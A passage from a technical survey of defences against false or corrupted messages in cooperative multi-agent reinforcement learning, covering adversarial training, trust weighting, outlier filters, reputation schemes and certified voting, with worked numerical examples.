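In response, the researchers treat attack and defence as a zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. The defender's score is the expected team return, and the attacker's is its negative. The defender looks for the filter that does best against the attacker that is worst for it:

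$$\max_{\zeta}\ \min_{\xi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, \xi, \zeta\right]$$

where $\zeta$ is the filter and $\xi$ the attacker. Their method, R-MACRL, keeps a population of filters and a population of attackers, which grow in turn. It adapts an existing method for large games called policy-space response oracles (PSRO).

A small example with invented numbers shows how the loop works. Suppose each side has two policies so far, and the researchers have measured the team's return for every pairing:

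| | Attacker A1 | Attacker A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter F1 | 40 | 28 |
| Filter F2 | 30 | 38 |

If the defender always uses F1, the attacker chooses A2 and the team earns 28. If it always uses F2, the attacker chooses A1 and the team earns 30. The defender can do better by choosing at random. If it uses F1 with probability $p$, the team expects $30 + 10p$ against A1 and $38 - 10p$ against A2. These are equal at $p = 0.4$, where the team expects 34 against either attacker. The attacker can hold the team to 34 against either filter by using A1 and A2 half of the time each. This pair of mixtures is a Nash equilibrium, so neither side can improve its result by changing only its own mixture.

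Each side now trains a new policy against the other side's mixture. Say the new attacker, A3, holds F1 to 34 and F2 to 29, so the defender's mixture earns only $0.4 \times 34 + 0.6 \times 29 = 31$. The new filter, F3, earns 37 against A1 and 35 against A2, an average of 36. The researchers add both policies to the table and measure the one missing pairing, F3 against A3:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
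| F1 | 40 | 28 | 34 |
| F2 | 30 | 38 | 29 |
| F3 | 37 | 35 | 33 |

The defender's best mixture now uses F1 a quarter of the time and F3 the rest. It guarantees 33.25 points, compared with 32 for the best mixture without F3. The loop repeats until neither side can find a policy that improves on those it already has, or until it reaches a set number of rounds.

The guarantee covers only the attackers in the table. In the first round, the defender was guaranteed 34 points against A1 and A2, but A3 reduced its score to 31. If the loop stops, reinforcement learning has failed to find a better attacker, but one may still exist, because reinforcement learning finds good policies but not necessarily the best ones. R-MACRL therefore trains the defender against a wider range of attacks, but it doesn't prove that the defender can withstand the rest.

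### How much the game adds

Xue and colleagues compared R-MACRL with the single filter, using the expected team return as the score:

| Team and task | R-MACRL | Single filter | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet, no penalty | 41.75 | 40.74 | 2.5% |
| CommNet, penalty | 35.38 | 31.91 | 10.9% |
| TarMAC, easy | −4.08 | −4.24 | 3.8% |
| TarMAC, hard | −9.33 | −9.80 | 4.8% |
| NDQ, three banelings | 12.36 | 11.32 | 9.2% |
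| NDQ, scout and two fighters | 17.70 | 16.33 | 8.4% |

R-MACRL did better in all six cases, and none of the confidence intervals overlap, so the advantage is probably real, but it is small. Each catch in Predator-Prey is worth 10 points, so the gain of 1.01 points in the task without a penalty equals about one more catch every ten episodes, and the gain of 3.47 points in the other task equals about one more every three. With two compromised agents, the gains on CommNet fell within the confidence intervals.

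Small gains like these are also hard to attribute to a particular method. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that tuning training settings alone, such as the learning rate and when to stop training, substantially improved robustness. So a comparison between two defences is most informative when researchers have tuned both equally carefully.

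The scores raise another doubt about the comparison with R-MACRL. If the original attack's reductions of 40% and 33% brought the CommNet teams down to the thresholds of 23 and 20 points, those teams earned about 38 and 30 points when unattacked. The single filter scored slightly more than that in the comparison, 40.74 and 31.91, which is too high for a team that had just lost 20% or 30% of its return to an adaptive attacker. The comparison therefore probably measures performance against attackers that the single filter handled well, although R-MACRL is meant to improve the worst case.

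The obvious next test is to freeze R-MACRL's final mixture of filters and train a new attacker against it, as the researchers did with the single filter. They don't report this test, although it would take little more than one further round of their own loop. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023) tested a related defence this way, fixing all the defended agents' parameters and then training a new black-box attacker against them. That attacker misled the team through the actions of an agent it controlled, so the results don't carry over to messages, but the same procedure would work for a message filter.

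### A varied population of attackers

*Communication-robust multi-agent learning by adaptable auxiliary multi-agent adversary generation* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents MA3C, a method that retrains the whole team instead of adding a filter. MA3C alternates between improving the team and improving a population of 20 attackers. The team learns from its reward alone, so nobody has to label the false messages.

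Each attacker can alter every message in the team at once, which makes it much stronger than a single compromised agent. A team of 11 has 110 one-way links, too many for one network to control easily, so Yuan and colleagues build each attacker from as many parts as the team has members. Part $i$ receives agent $i$'s observations and changes the messages that agent $i$ sends. All parts share one reward, the negative of the team's. A budget limits how much they can change each message. In the StarCraft tasks, for instance, the changes to the numbers in a message must add up to a fixed total.

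An attacker population is of little use if all its members do the same thing. MA3C keeps them different in the following way:

1. It picks a quarter of the attackers at random and trains each of them further against the current team, which produces five new attackers.
2. It runs ten episodes with each new attacker and records what the team does. A network $f$ turns each recording $\tau_j^k$ into a vector, and their average, $z_j = \frac{1}{10}\sum_k f(\tau_j^k)$, describes attacker $j$.
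3. It finds the existing attacker with the most similar description. If the two are far enough apart, the new attacker joins the population and the oldest one leaves. Otherwise, only the more damaging of the two stays.
4. After ten rounds of this, the team resumes training and meets a randomly chosen attacker in each episode.

The descriptions depend on how the team behaves, so two attackers count as similar if they cause the same mistakes, even if their false messages are very different. In the StarCraft task with a scout and two fighters, one attacker made a fighter wander off, leaving the other to fight alone. Another altered the scout's messages so both fighters went to a false location. A third kept the fighters passive during the battle.

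The team trains to maximise its average result against the population of attackers, whereas R-MACRL maximises the worst-case result. A team that copes with 19 attackers but always loses to the twentieth would still have a high average. New versions of that attacker would probably stay in the population because they are so damaging, but the training objective doesn't require the team to learn to beat them.

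### What MA3C was able to withstand

The main tests used three kinds of task, all with teams that share their observations. In Hallway, agents start at different places in separate corridors and must reach the goal at the same moment. The StarCraft tasks pair a scout with two fighters or with ten banelings. In Gold Panner, which the researchers designed, only one of three agents can see the gold, and it must bring the others there so that all three can load it together.

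Yuan and colleagues compared MA3C with an undefended team and with three teams trained in simpler ways. The first trained with random noise in its messages, the second against a single attacker that kept improving, along with its earlier versions, and the third against a population of attackers that was not deliberately kept varied. The table gives each team's success rate against a new set of trained attackers, except that the first column of results shows the undefended team without an attack.

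| Task | Undefended, no attack | Undefended | Noise | Single attacker | Plain population | MA3C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, two corridors | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Hallway, three corridors | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| StarCraft, scout and two fighters | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| StarCraft, scout and ten banelings | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
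| Gold Panner, four regions | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Gold Panner, nine regions | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

MA3C had or tied for the highest success rate in every task. Its gains over the undefended team are far larger than R-MACRL's, partly because Xue and colleagues compared R-MACRL with a team that already had a filter. The task with ten banelings is weak evidence, since the attack hardly affected even the undefended team. When there was no attack, MA3C's success rate was at most six points below the undefended team's, and in one StarCraft task it was five points higher.

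The results for Gold Panner don't support the claim that training against a population of attackers is better than training against a single one. MA3C and single-attacker training have the same scores and the same reported spread between runs in both versions, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. Training against the plain population did worse than single-attacker training in both versions.

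Training against a single attacker failed differently in Hallway, where the trained teams succeeded only 52% of the time with two corridors and 67% with three, even without an attack. The spread across runs with three corridors is what we would see if one run out of three had failed completely, so this training may sometimes prevent a team from learning the task at all. Sun and colleagues also found training against attackers to be an unreliable baseline.

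Training against a population of skilled attackers doesn't automatically prepare a team for disturbances that no skilled attacker would choose, such as random noise. In the Hallway with three corridors, MA3C succeeded 98% of the time against trained attackers but only 79% of the time under random noise, although its results under noise varied widely between runs. The team that had trained with noise succeeded every time under noise but only 13% of the time against trained attackers.

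The test attackers were new to the team, but they altered messages in the same way as the attackers in training and, in the main tests, with the same budget. In the StarCraft task with two fighters, Yuan and colleagues also trained the team with a budget of 10 and tested it with budgets from 5 to 80. Every method did worse as the budget grew, and MA3C kept the highest win rate throughout. In other tests with much larger budgets, MA3C teams adapted faster than teams that started from scratch, but this required further training under the new attacks. No attacker in these tests replaced a message entirely or waited until a critical moment to lie.

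Sun and colleagues' voting defence failed in most of the main tests, which is unsurprising because it assumes that fewer than half of the messages are false and the attackers altered all of them. Yuan and colleagues therefore ran a further test in which the attackers altered only some of the links. MA3C succeeded 81% of the time in StarCraft and 86% in Gold Panner, compared with 60% and 17% for the voting defence. But both tasks have teams of three, so each agent receives only two messages, and the voting defence has no guarantee if even one of them is false. Its 23% success rate in Gold Panner without any attack is stronger evidence of a weakness. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the defence ignores the one message that matters when it votes over subsets.

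Training with MA3C on the four-region Gold Panner task took just over five days, compared with about 30 hours for training against a single attacker and nine hours for ordinary training. A population of five attackers also worked well in this task, so designers may be able to shorten the training. Keeping the attackers different from one another mattered more than the size of the population. When a simpler network was used to describe the attackers, the success rate against trained attackers fell from 81% to 73%, close to the plain population's 68%.

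### Training with the most important links blocked

Ma and colleagues' method, DMAC, spreads communication more evenly across a team's links. The team trains without false messages, while an adversary learns which links matter most and blocks them. The researchers applied DMAC to T2MAC and I2C on four tasks and report that it improved robustness more than R-MACRL or Sun and colleagues' voting defence did.

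The tests of DMAC used false content, including a learned white-box attack and random messages. Neither appears in its training, so the team faced a different kind of attack from the one it had practised against, whereas MA3C's main tests changed only the attacker. On the StarCraft task with nine agents, T2MAC's win rate under the learned attack rose from 27.8% to 60.4%. This recovered about three fifths of the drop caused by the attack, but the team still lost about two battles in five.

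It isn't obvious that practice with missing messages should help against false ones. When a link is blocked, an expected message doesn't arrive, and the receiver can learn to treat that as a cue to rely on other senders. A false message does arrive and looks like information, so the receiver gets no such cue.

Training is more likely to help by spreading influence across senders. Suppose a drone estimates a position as a weighted average of eight reports, with a weight of 0.65 for one teammate and 0.05 for each of the other seven. If the important teammate's report is wrong by 8 m, the estimate moves by 5.2 m. If training evens out the weights to 0.125 each, the same error moves it by only 1 m. But an 8 m error from any of the other seven now also moves it by 1 m, up from 0.4 m. Even weights therefore protect the team against an attacker who can choose the most influential sender, but help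 one who happens to capture a drone that would otherwise have had little influence.

Spreading weight across reports has two further limits. If every report is wrong by 8 m in the same direction, the estimate shifts by 8 m whatever the weights. If nothing caps the size of an error, one attacker can offset a smaller weight by sending a larger number, as with CommNet's average. DMAC should therefore help most when the attacker controls few senders and the receiver rejects extreme values.

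Robustness to one kind of disturbance often doesn't carry over to another. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* found that teams that tolerated noise in every agent's actions could still fail when noise affected just one agent's observations. DMAC's results are an encouraging exception, but they don't establish that training with missing messages generally prepares a team for false ones.

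DMAC might work better with a detector like Xue and colleagues'. If the detector dropped suspect messages instead of trying to repair them, it would turn false content into missing content, which a DMAC team is trained to handle. The team would then no longer need a reconstructor trained on one attacker's behaviour. Neither group tested this combination, and an adaptive attacker could still learn to get past the detector or make it drop honest messages.

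## Can agents learn whom to trust?

A receiver can give a doubtful message a low trust weight, which is a number that sets how much the message influences the receiver's action. This is an alternative to repairing the message, as Xue and colleagues' filter tries to do. Trust weights work well against liars that don't know how the receiver calculates them, but a liar that does know can still do serious harm by keeping its lies small enough to pass. The main experiments also don't test a liar that behaves honestly until the receiver trusts it.

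### Do the neighbours' reports agree?

Agents that are close together see similar things, so their reports should agree. *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) uses this expected agreement to compute a trust weight. Each agent compresses its observation into a short vector and sends it with a standard deviation for every number. A Gaussian process learns from honest data, without examples of attacks, how strongly these vectors correlate for agents at given relative positions. It treats the values at different positions as jointly normal, with correlations that depend on those positions.

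The receiver considers three explanations for each message:

- the truth, which should fit the other agents' reports;
- a plausible lie, which describes a scene that could exist but has nothing to do with the sender's surroundings;
- an implausible lie, which may be unlike anything an honest agent would send.

A hypothesis $H$ assigns one of these explanations to every agent in range. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each hypothesis, and the confidence that agent $j$ is truthful is the total probability of the hypotheses in which it tells the truth:

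$$c_i(j) = \sum_{H:\ j\ \text{truthful}} P(H \mid \text{messages, positions})$$

This confidence then scales the message inside the receiver's graph neural network:

$$f_i = \sigma\left(W_0 z_i + \sum_{j} \frac{c_i(j)}{\sqrt{|N_i||N_j|}}\, W_1 z_j\right)$$

Here $z_j$ is a sample from the distribution that agent $j$ sent, $W_0$ and $W_1$ are learned matrices, $|N_i|$ is the number of agents in range of agent $i$, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. With six agents there are 3⁶ = 729 hypotheses, but only 13 if the receiver assumes at most one liar.

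A simplified case shows how the weights behave. Suppose honest readings average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and readings from two neighbouring drones have a correlation of 0.9. A drone measures 1, so an honest neighbour should report about 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.44. A plausible lie could be any typical reading. If the drone starts with a 90% belief that its neighbour is honest and ignores implausible lies, it arrives at these weights:

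| Neighbour's report | Confidence | Confidence × report |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 97% | 0.97 |
| 0.0 | 71% | 0.00 |
| −0.3 | 33% | −0.10 |
| −1.0 | 0.3% | −0.003 |

A lie of −1 has almost no influence. A liar who knows the formula would report about −0.3, which pushes the sum as far in the wrong direction as the weights allow. That report contributes only a tenth of what a report of −1 would contribute without weights, but the receiver also loses the 0.97 that an honest report would have added. If the neighbour is so far away that the correlation is zero, the truth and a plausible lie fit equally well, and every report keeps the initial 90%. The method therefore can't check reports from places that nobody else can see.

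### Informed and uninformed liars

In the first experiment, six agents each saw a patch of 9 × 9 pixels from a small image and had to decide whether it showed an aeroplane or a car. The researchers tested four kinds of unreliable agent. The faulty one had no goal. The naive one had learned to mislead the team but knew nothing about a defence. The cautious one suspected a defence, so it kept its messages within the normal range. The omniscient one knew the defence fully and adapted its attack to it. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

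| Defence | No liar | Faulty | Naive | Cautious | Omniscient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 74.2 | 50.2 | 54.9 | – |
| Checks each message on its own | 74.5 | 72.7 | 73.3 | – | 54.0 |
| Compares messages with each other | 76.2 | 74.6 | 75.2 | 73.5 | 63.5 |

The omniscient liar in the second row and the cautious liar in the third are the same agent. Each of its messages looks normal on its own, so checking messages individually left the team at 54.0% accuracy, barely better than guessing. Comparing the messages exposed the contradictions and raised accuracy to 73.5%.

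The omniscient liar in the last row removed about half of the team's advantage over guessing. It increased the team's loss, the error measure used in training, by 29%, whereas the naive liar increased the loss of an undefended team by 578%. The weights themselves removed only 15% of the harm that the omniscient liar's messages did to a team without weights, and most of the protection came from forcing the liar to send less harmful messages.

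The receiver also has to assume a maximum number of liars. In a team of eight with two cautious liars, accuracy was 57.8% when the receivers allowed for one liar and 74.8% when they allowed for two. Assuming too many liars reduced accuracy much less. With one actual liar, accuracy fell from 76.8% to 75.1% when the receivers allowed for three. However, the number of hypotheses grows quickly as the assumed maximum rises.

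The second experiment used the standard coverage task and the self-interested agent from Blumenkamp and Prorok's earlier work. The table shows the percentage of free cells that the whole team covered in 58 timesteps, about the time six perfect agents would need to cover them all.

| Team | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| All honest | 71.9 | 70.4 |
| Naive liar | 44.5 | 64.9 |
| Omniscient liar | 52.6 | 56.5 |

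Each honest agent covered 8.3% of the cells when the omniscient liar was present, compared with 11.7% in an honest team and 7.6% in an honest team with communication switched off. So the liar removed most of the benefit of communicating, although some of the loss came from competition for cells. It might have done more damage with better training, because the researchers made its task harder by calculating its weights as if every agent were in range.

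Mitchell and colleagues argue that no filter can catch every liar without also harming honest teams, because a capable liar can make its messages arbitrarily similar to honest ones. They propose judging a filter by the damage done by the strongest attack that gets past it, which is a stricter and more useful standard than the share of lies it detects.

### Giving each message its own say

A network that mixes all messages together makes it hard to reduce one sender's influence in a predictable way. Yu, Qiu and colleagues, in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, designed a policy called ADMAC that keeps the contributions separate. It turns each message into a list of scores, one for each action, and adds the lists:

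$$v_i = b(h_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}\, q(o_i, m_j), \qquad P(a_i = k) = \frac{e^{v_i[k]}}{\sum_l e^{v_i[l]}}$$

The function $b$ scores the actions using the agent's own memory $h_i$, and $q$ scores them using message $m_j$ and the agent's observation $o_i$. The weight $w_{ij}$, between 0 and 1, is an estimate of the message's reliability.

Suppose a drone can turn left or right, and its own scores are 1 for left and 0 for right. An honest message adds 1 to left, and a false one adds 4 to right. If both messages have a weight of 1, the totals are 2 for left and 4 for right, and the drone turns left 12% of the time. If the honest message has a weight of 0.9 and the false one 0.1, the totals are 1.9 for left and 0.4 for right, and the drone turns left 82% of the time. The researchers prove that lowering a message's weight always reduces the probability of the action it favours most.

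This structure has two drawbacks. A sum of separate scores can't express cases where the right action depends on two messages together, such as when one teammate reports a direction and another reports that the map is upside down. The agent's memory also records only its own observations, so a true message is lost at the next timestep unless the sender repeats it. The same limit keeps false messages from staying in memory, whereas in RIAL they can.

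The researchers train the reliability estimator after the policy:

1. They train the team without attacks.
2. They run the team again and replace some messages with random ones and others with messages calculated to make the receiver's best action less likely. The best action is the one it would most probably have taken without the attack.
3. They label a message reliable if it gives the best action an above-average score. A false message that supports the right action counts as reliable, and a true message that doesn't support it counts as unreliable.
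4. They train a classifier on about 300,000 examples to predict this label from the receiver's memory, its observation and the message.

A drone that has already searched a place and found nothing can then discount a message that the target is there. Unlike Mitchell and colleagues' method, the estimator never compares messages with each other, so it doesn't need an honest majority but also can't benefit from agreement among honest teammates.

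### Four attacks on ADMAC

Yu and colleagues measured how long teams of five agents took to finish each of three tasks. They used four attacks that the estimator hadn't been trained on. One added random noise to messages. Another generated ten random messages and sent the most harmful. The other two followed the gradient of the victim's action probabilities, one for a single step and the other for five.

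Random noise did the least damage in the paper's tests, and ADMAC performed best overall. When the attacker altered 30% of messages, the reliability estimator helped most against the three attacks that selected or calculated harmful messages. Training the team against attacks also helped under strong attacks but made the team slightly slower when there was no attack. A hypothetical estimator that always gave the correct label did better than the trained one, so misjudged messages still slowed the team.

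All three of the harmful attacks tried to make the best action less likely, as one of the training attacks did, so they were more familiar than they sound. The researchers don't say whether the attacker took the estimator into account. The results are good evidence that the estimator can cope with new ways of calculating a false message, but they provide little evidence about how it would handle an adaptive attacker that learns which lies it accepts.

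### A filter for drones that are already trained

*Trust-Based Information Filtering for Robust Decentralized Execution of Pre-Trained MARL Policies* (Rudzītis and Chiumento, 2025) adds a filter to a trained policy without retraining it. The policy keeps three simulated drones in a V formation in two dimensions. The researchers recorded 100 flights with reliable communication, which gave them about 60,000 examples of normal reports. For each report, they calculated features such as how much it had changed since the previous timestep, whether the change in position matched the reported speed, and where the drone was within the formation.

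An existing algorithm, the local outlier factor, then flags reports that don't fit. It compares how closely the normal examples surround a new report with how closely they surround that report's 20 nearest neighbours. If the new report lies in a much emptier region, the filter rejects it and substitutes the average of the sender's recent reports. This very simple form of repair requires no examples of attacks.

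The faulty messages in the tests repeated an old report, contained a constant error, or contained random noise. The filter's F1 score, which combines the share of bad messages it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, was 0.999 out of 1. The score was still 0.997 when the filter used only the change since the previous timestep.

The drones benefited much less than these scores suggest. The mean formation error fell by 6.8% overall (9.5% with noise, 6.8% with constant errors and 3.8% with repeated reports). The substitute may be part of the reason, because if it averages a moving drone's last five positions, it is on average three timesteps out of date. False messages may also have done little harm to begin with, because each drone gets its own position and its target point from sources that the faults don't affect.

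The percentages don't show how much of the damage from faults was undone, because they compare total formation errors and the researchers don't give the error without faults. A 6.8% reduction would undo three quarters of the damage if faults had raised the error from 10 m to 11 m, but only 14% if they had raised it from 10 m to 20 m.

The false alarm rate is also uncertain. The researchers set the threshold to flag the most unusual 5% of normal data, which would mean about ten false alarms per sender in a flight of 200 timesteps. They don't report a separate false alarm rate for the tests, but it must have been well below 5% to allow an F1 score of 0.999, unless honest messages made up only a few per cent of the test data.

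The near-perfect detection is probably partly due to how the faults were introduced. The researchers corrupted between 10% and 30% of messages. If the corrupted messages were scattered among good ones, a constant error would cause an easily spotted jump each time. A compromised drone could instead shift its reported position by 5 cm per timestep, making the report 10 m off after 200 timesteps without any sudden change. The checks on speed and formation might catch this, but Rudzītis and Chiumento leave attackers that imitate normal behaviour to future work.

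### Learning distrust from rewards

An agent can also learn from its rewards that a teammate is a bad guide. Konan, Seraj and Gombolay (2022), in *Iterated Reasoning with Mutual Information in Cooperative and Byzantine Decentralized Teaming*, let neighbouring agents exchange vectors describing what they intend to do and revise their plans in response. Training then adjusts how each agent reacts. In simplified form, the update for agent $i$ is

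$$\Delta\theta_i \propto A_i\, \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid a_j, o_i)$$

where $a_j$ is its neighbour's intended action and $A_i$ is the advantage. If coordinating with the neighbour turns out worse than expected, $A_i$ is negative and the agent becomes less likely to react in the same way again.

The researchers tested this in a game in which a row of pistons moves a ball, with the middle piston acting at random throughout training. The version that learned from both good and bad outcomes outperformed two methods that always strengthened the connection between neighbours. But a piston acting at random isn't trying to deceive its neighbours, and they had all of training to learn to ignore it. If a different piston failed after training, nothing in the trained policy would reduce that piston's influence. The experiment therefore doesn't support the paper's broader claim that the method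 can handle corrupt teammates who spread false information.

In *Trust-based Consensus in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Fung, Darvariu and colleagues, 2022), each agent keeps a list of neighbours it trusts. At each step, it can switch its trust in only one neighbour on or off, so cutting off three unreliable neighbours takes at least three steps. It learns when to switch by trial and error, with a penalty of −1 if it fails to reach the correct agreement. An agent can therefore respond to a neighbour that becomes unreliable later, but only if training has taught it to recognise that kind of behaviour.

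### Earning trust and then spending it

Mitchell and colleagues' weights depend only on the messages of the current timestep, and ADMAC's estimator doesn't use earlier messages either. A liar therefore can't build up a good reputation with either method, but a drone caught lying isn't trusted any less at the next timestep. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using a sender's whole history to limit how it can lie, but a liar could exploit this by sending honest messages first to gain trust.

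*Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) uses a simple way to keep such a record. Each transmission from robot $j$ gives robot $i$ a trust observation $\alpha_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, where values above one half suggest that the transmission is legitimate. The robot adds these up:

$$\beta_{ij}(t) = \sum_{s=0}^{t}\left(\alpha_{ij}(s) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

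The sum is useful when single observations are noisy and a robot is either honest or malicious throughout. But suppose a captured drone first sends 100 honest messages that each score 0.8, which earns it 30 points. If each lie then scores 0.2 and the receiver trusts any sender with a positive total, the drone can lie 99 times and still be trusted.

*Trust Management in the Internet of Everything* (2022) calls alternating between good and bad behaviour an on-off attack. It also describes bad-mouthing, in which attackers damage an honest agent's reputation with false ratings. If drones shared their trust scores, bad-mouthing would become possible because attackers could falsify those scores as well as other messages.

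One way to counter on-off attacks is to make trust easier to lose than to gain. *DynaTrust* (2026), a defence for teams of language-model agents, counts evidence for and against each agent and gives bad behaviour much more weight. Suppose each agent starts with one good point and one bad point, and trust is the share of points that are good. After 98 good messages worth one point each, trust is 99%. A lie that counts as one point lowers it only to 98%, while a lie that counts as 50 points lowers it to 66%. If the receiver mistakes an honest sender's true message for a lie, trust in that sender falls just as much.

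A track record can't prevent an agent's first serious lie, though. Standen and colleagues' results suggest that a few well-timed changes can do much of the damage, so a liar may not need to be trusted afterwards.

A long record may be more useful for finding compromised agents after an incident. *BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) ranked simulated traffic lights that share information by how suspicious they looked over a whole run. The evidence included the pattern of each light's actions and how the trained policy distributed its communication. In a network of 25 lights with about 10% compromised, a light whose sensor readings had been inverted ranked as more suspicious than an honest one in 84% of pairs, which still left three or four honest lights above the average compromised one.

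With 100 lights, the figure reached 98% for lights stuck on one setting and for lights that attacked together. No single kind of evidence worked best against every attack. The detector was also given the share of compromised lights, which an operator normally wouldn't know. The test didn't include compromised lights that appeared honest at first.

### When the surprising report is true

In the simplified example, the neighbour's report of −1 could be true, perhaps because a wall separates what the two drones can see, but it would still have a weight of only 0.3%. Reports that repeat what the receiver could have guessed keep nearly all their weight but add little information. A method that measures trust by agreement is therefore most likely to reject honest messages when they are most useful.

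Average results can hide the loss of surprising but honest messages. Mitchell and colleagues tuned their image experiment so that honest agents received an average weight of 0.9. That average would also result if the most surprising 10% of honest messages got no weight and the rest got full weight. Ma and colleagues found that, without an attack, Xue and colleagues' filter lowered a StarCraft team's win rate only from 81.2% to 80.9%, even though it wrongly altered some honest messages. This small average drop doesn't show what happens when one scout has seen something that nobody else has.

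When Mitchell and colleagues tested a median filter by replacing the sum in the receiver's network with a median, an honest team's coverage fell from 71.9% to 50.9%, not much above the 45.9% it achieved without communication. They attribute the drop to the median removing most honest messages along with false ones. Some of it may also have come from changing the calculation without retraining the policy. Their own confidence weights, which weigh messages by expected agreement, reduced the honest team's coverage by only 1.5 percentage points.

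Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator becomes less reliable when messages carry unique information. One of their tasks, Treasure Hunt, depends on such information, because each agent knows where its own treasure is but needs another agent to collect it. ADMAC still did well overall, but the researchers didn't analyze true but surprising messages separately, so the result doesn't show how often the estimator rejected them.

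The table shows which of the difficult cases the experiments covered.

| Study | What the receiver relies on | Liar that stays within normal patterns | Liar that first earns trust | Surprising but true report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | Other messages at the same moment | Tested | Not tested | Only through average performance |
| Yu and colleagues | Its own observations and memory | Not tested | Not tested | Indirectly, in Treasure Hunt |
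| Rudzītis and Chiumento | Earlier reports and the formation | Left to future work | Not tested | Not tested |
| Konan and colleagues | Rewards during training | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

*Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach to surprising observations. Its method, designed mainly for noisy channels, gives more weight to observations that differ from the receiver's own, because these add the most information. It measures similarity on a scale from −1 to 1. If one teammate's observation scores 0.9 and another's scores −0.5, the second gets about 80% of the weight. An agent that invented a surprising observation would therefore have a strong influence on the team, just as an honest agent reporting a real one would.

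## What can be guaranteed when fewer than half of the messages are false?

An agent that receives mostly honest messages can choose its actions by a vote that the false ones can't fully control. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Multi-Agent Communication* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea in the Ablated Message Ensemble (AME), which comes with a certificate, a proof that a bound holds under every attack of a stated size, including adaptive ones. AME's certificate ensures that the agent's action stays within the range of what honest messages would have suggested. The action can still be a bad one, and the vote works against a teammate who is the only one to know something important.

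### A vote over small sets of messages

In a team of $N$ agents, each agent receives $N-1$ messages. The designer picks a smaller number $k$, and AME then works as follows:

1. The team trains without attackers. At each timestep, an agent receives only $k$ messages, chosen at random, and learns to act on these and its own history.
2. After deployment, the agent runs the trained policy once on every possible set of $k$ messages. Each run proposes an action.
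3. If the actions are discrete, such as directions on a grid, the agent takes the one with the most proposals. If they are continuous, such as an acceleration, it takes the median proposal, separately for each component.

In symbols, $\hat\pi$ is the trained policy, $\tau$ the agent's history and $m_S$ the messages in a set $S$ of size $k$. The agent's action is

$$\tilde\pi(\tau, m) = \arg\max_a \sum_S \mathbf{1}\left[\hat\pi(\tau, m_S) = a\right] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \tilde\pi(\tau, m) = \mathrm{median}_S\; \hat\pi(\tau, m_S)$$

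for discrete and continuous actions respectively. The vote compares actions rather than messages. A median of reported positions makes sense only because every report is a position, whereas AME can also handle learned vectors whose numbers have no obvious meaning.

### Counting clean pairs

With nine agents and $k = 2$, the victim receives eight messages, which form 28 pairs. If two messages are false, the other six form 15 pairs without a false message. The remaining 13 are tainted, meaning they contain at least one false message, and in the worst case the attacker decides what all 13 propose.

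For continuous actions, the certificate requires more than half of the sets to be clean. With $C$ false messages, this condition is

$$\binom{N-1-C}{k} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

and 15 of 28 pairs satisfy it. The proof is short. Suppose the attacker makes all 13 tainted pairs propose extremely high values. In a sorted list, the 15 clean proposals come first, and the median lies halfway between the 14th and 15th values, which are both clean. The same argument applies to extremely low values, so the median can't leave the range of the clean proposals.

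For discrete actions, the winning action needs more votes than there are tainted sets:

$$u_{max} > \binom{N-1}{k} - \binom{N-1-C}{k}$$

With two false messages, the action needs at least 14 of the 28 votes. At most 13 votes can come from tainted pairs, so at least one clean pair must have proposed the action. The agent can check this condition at every timestep by counting votes, without knowing which messages are false, but it has to assume a value for $C$.

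The table shows how the numbers change for a team of nine. Each cell gives the number of clean sets, the total number of sets and, in brackets, the number of votes a discrete action needs.

| False messages | $k = 1$ | $k = 2$ | $k = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 of 8 (2) | 21 of 28 (8) | 35 of 56 (22) |
| 2 | 6 of 8 (3) | 15 of 28 (14) | 20 of 56 (37) |
| 3 | 5 of 8 (4) | 10 of 28 (19) | 10 of 56 (47) |

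With three false messages, only 10 of the 28 pairs are clean, and the certificate for continuous actions fails at $k = 2$. It still holds at $k = 1$, where five of the eight proposals are clean. For continuous actions, $k = 1$ works whenever fewer than half of the messages are false. These counts assume that nobody can invent extra teammates, which authentication has to ensure.

The discrete certificate also requires enough agreement among the honest messages. If the 15 clean pairs split evenly among three directions, an attacker with 13 votes can make the agent choose a fourth. The agent could detect that the winning action had too few votes for the certificate, but it would still have to act. Sun and colleagues suggest switching to a policy trained with a larger $k$ when votes are too scattered. Larger sets contain more information, so their proposals may agree better. But with two false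 messages, moving from pairs to triples raises the required share of votes from 50% to 66%.

### From one action to a whole episode

An agent is trained to maximize its return, and a series of individually reasonable actions can still produce a low return. Sun and colleagues therefore also prove bounds on the return of one victim, assuming that its teammates follow fixed policies.

For discrete actions, the return under attack is at least as high as the lowest return the trained policy could earn without an attack, with the worst random choice of $k$ messages at every timestep. This follows from the action certificate, because the policy would choose each action given some set of $k$ clean messages. The same episode could therefore have happened without an attacker if the random selection had picked those sets.

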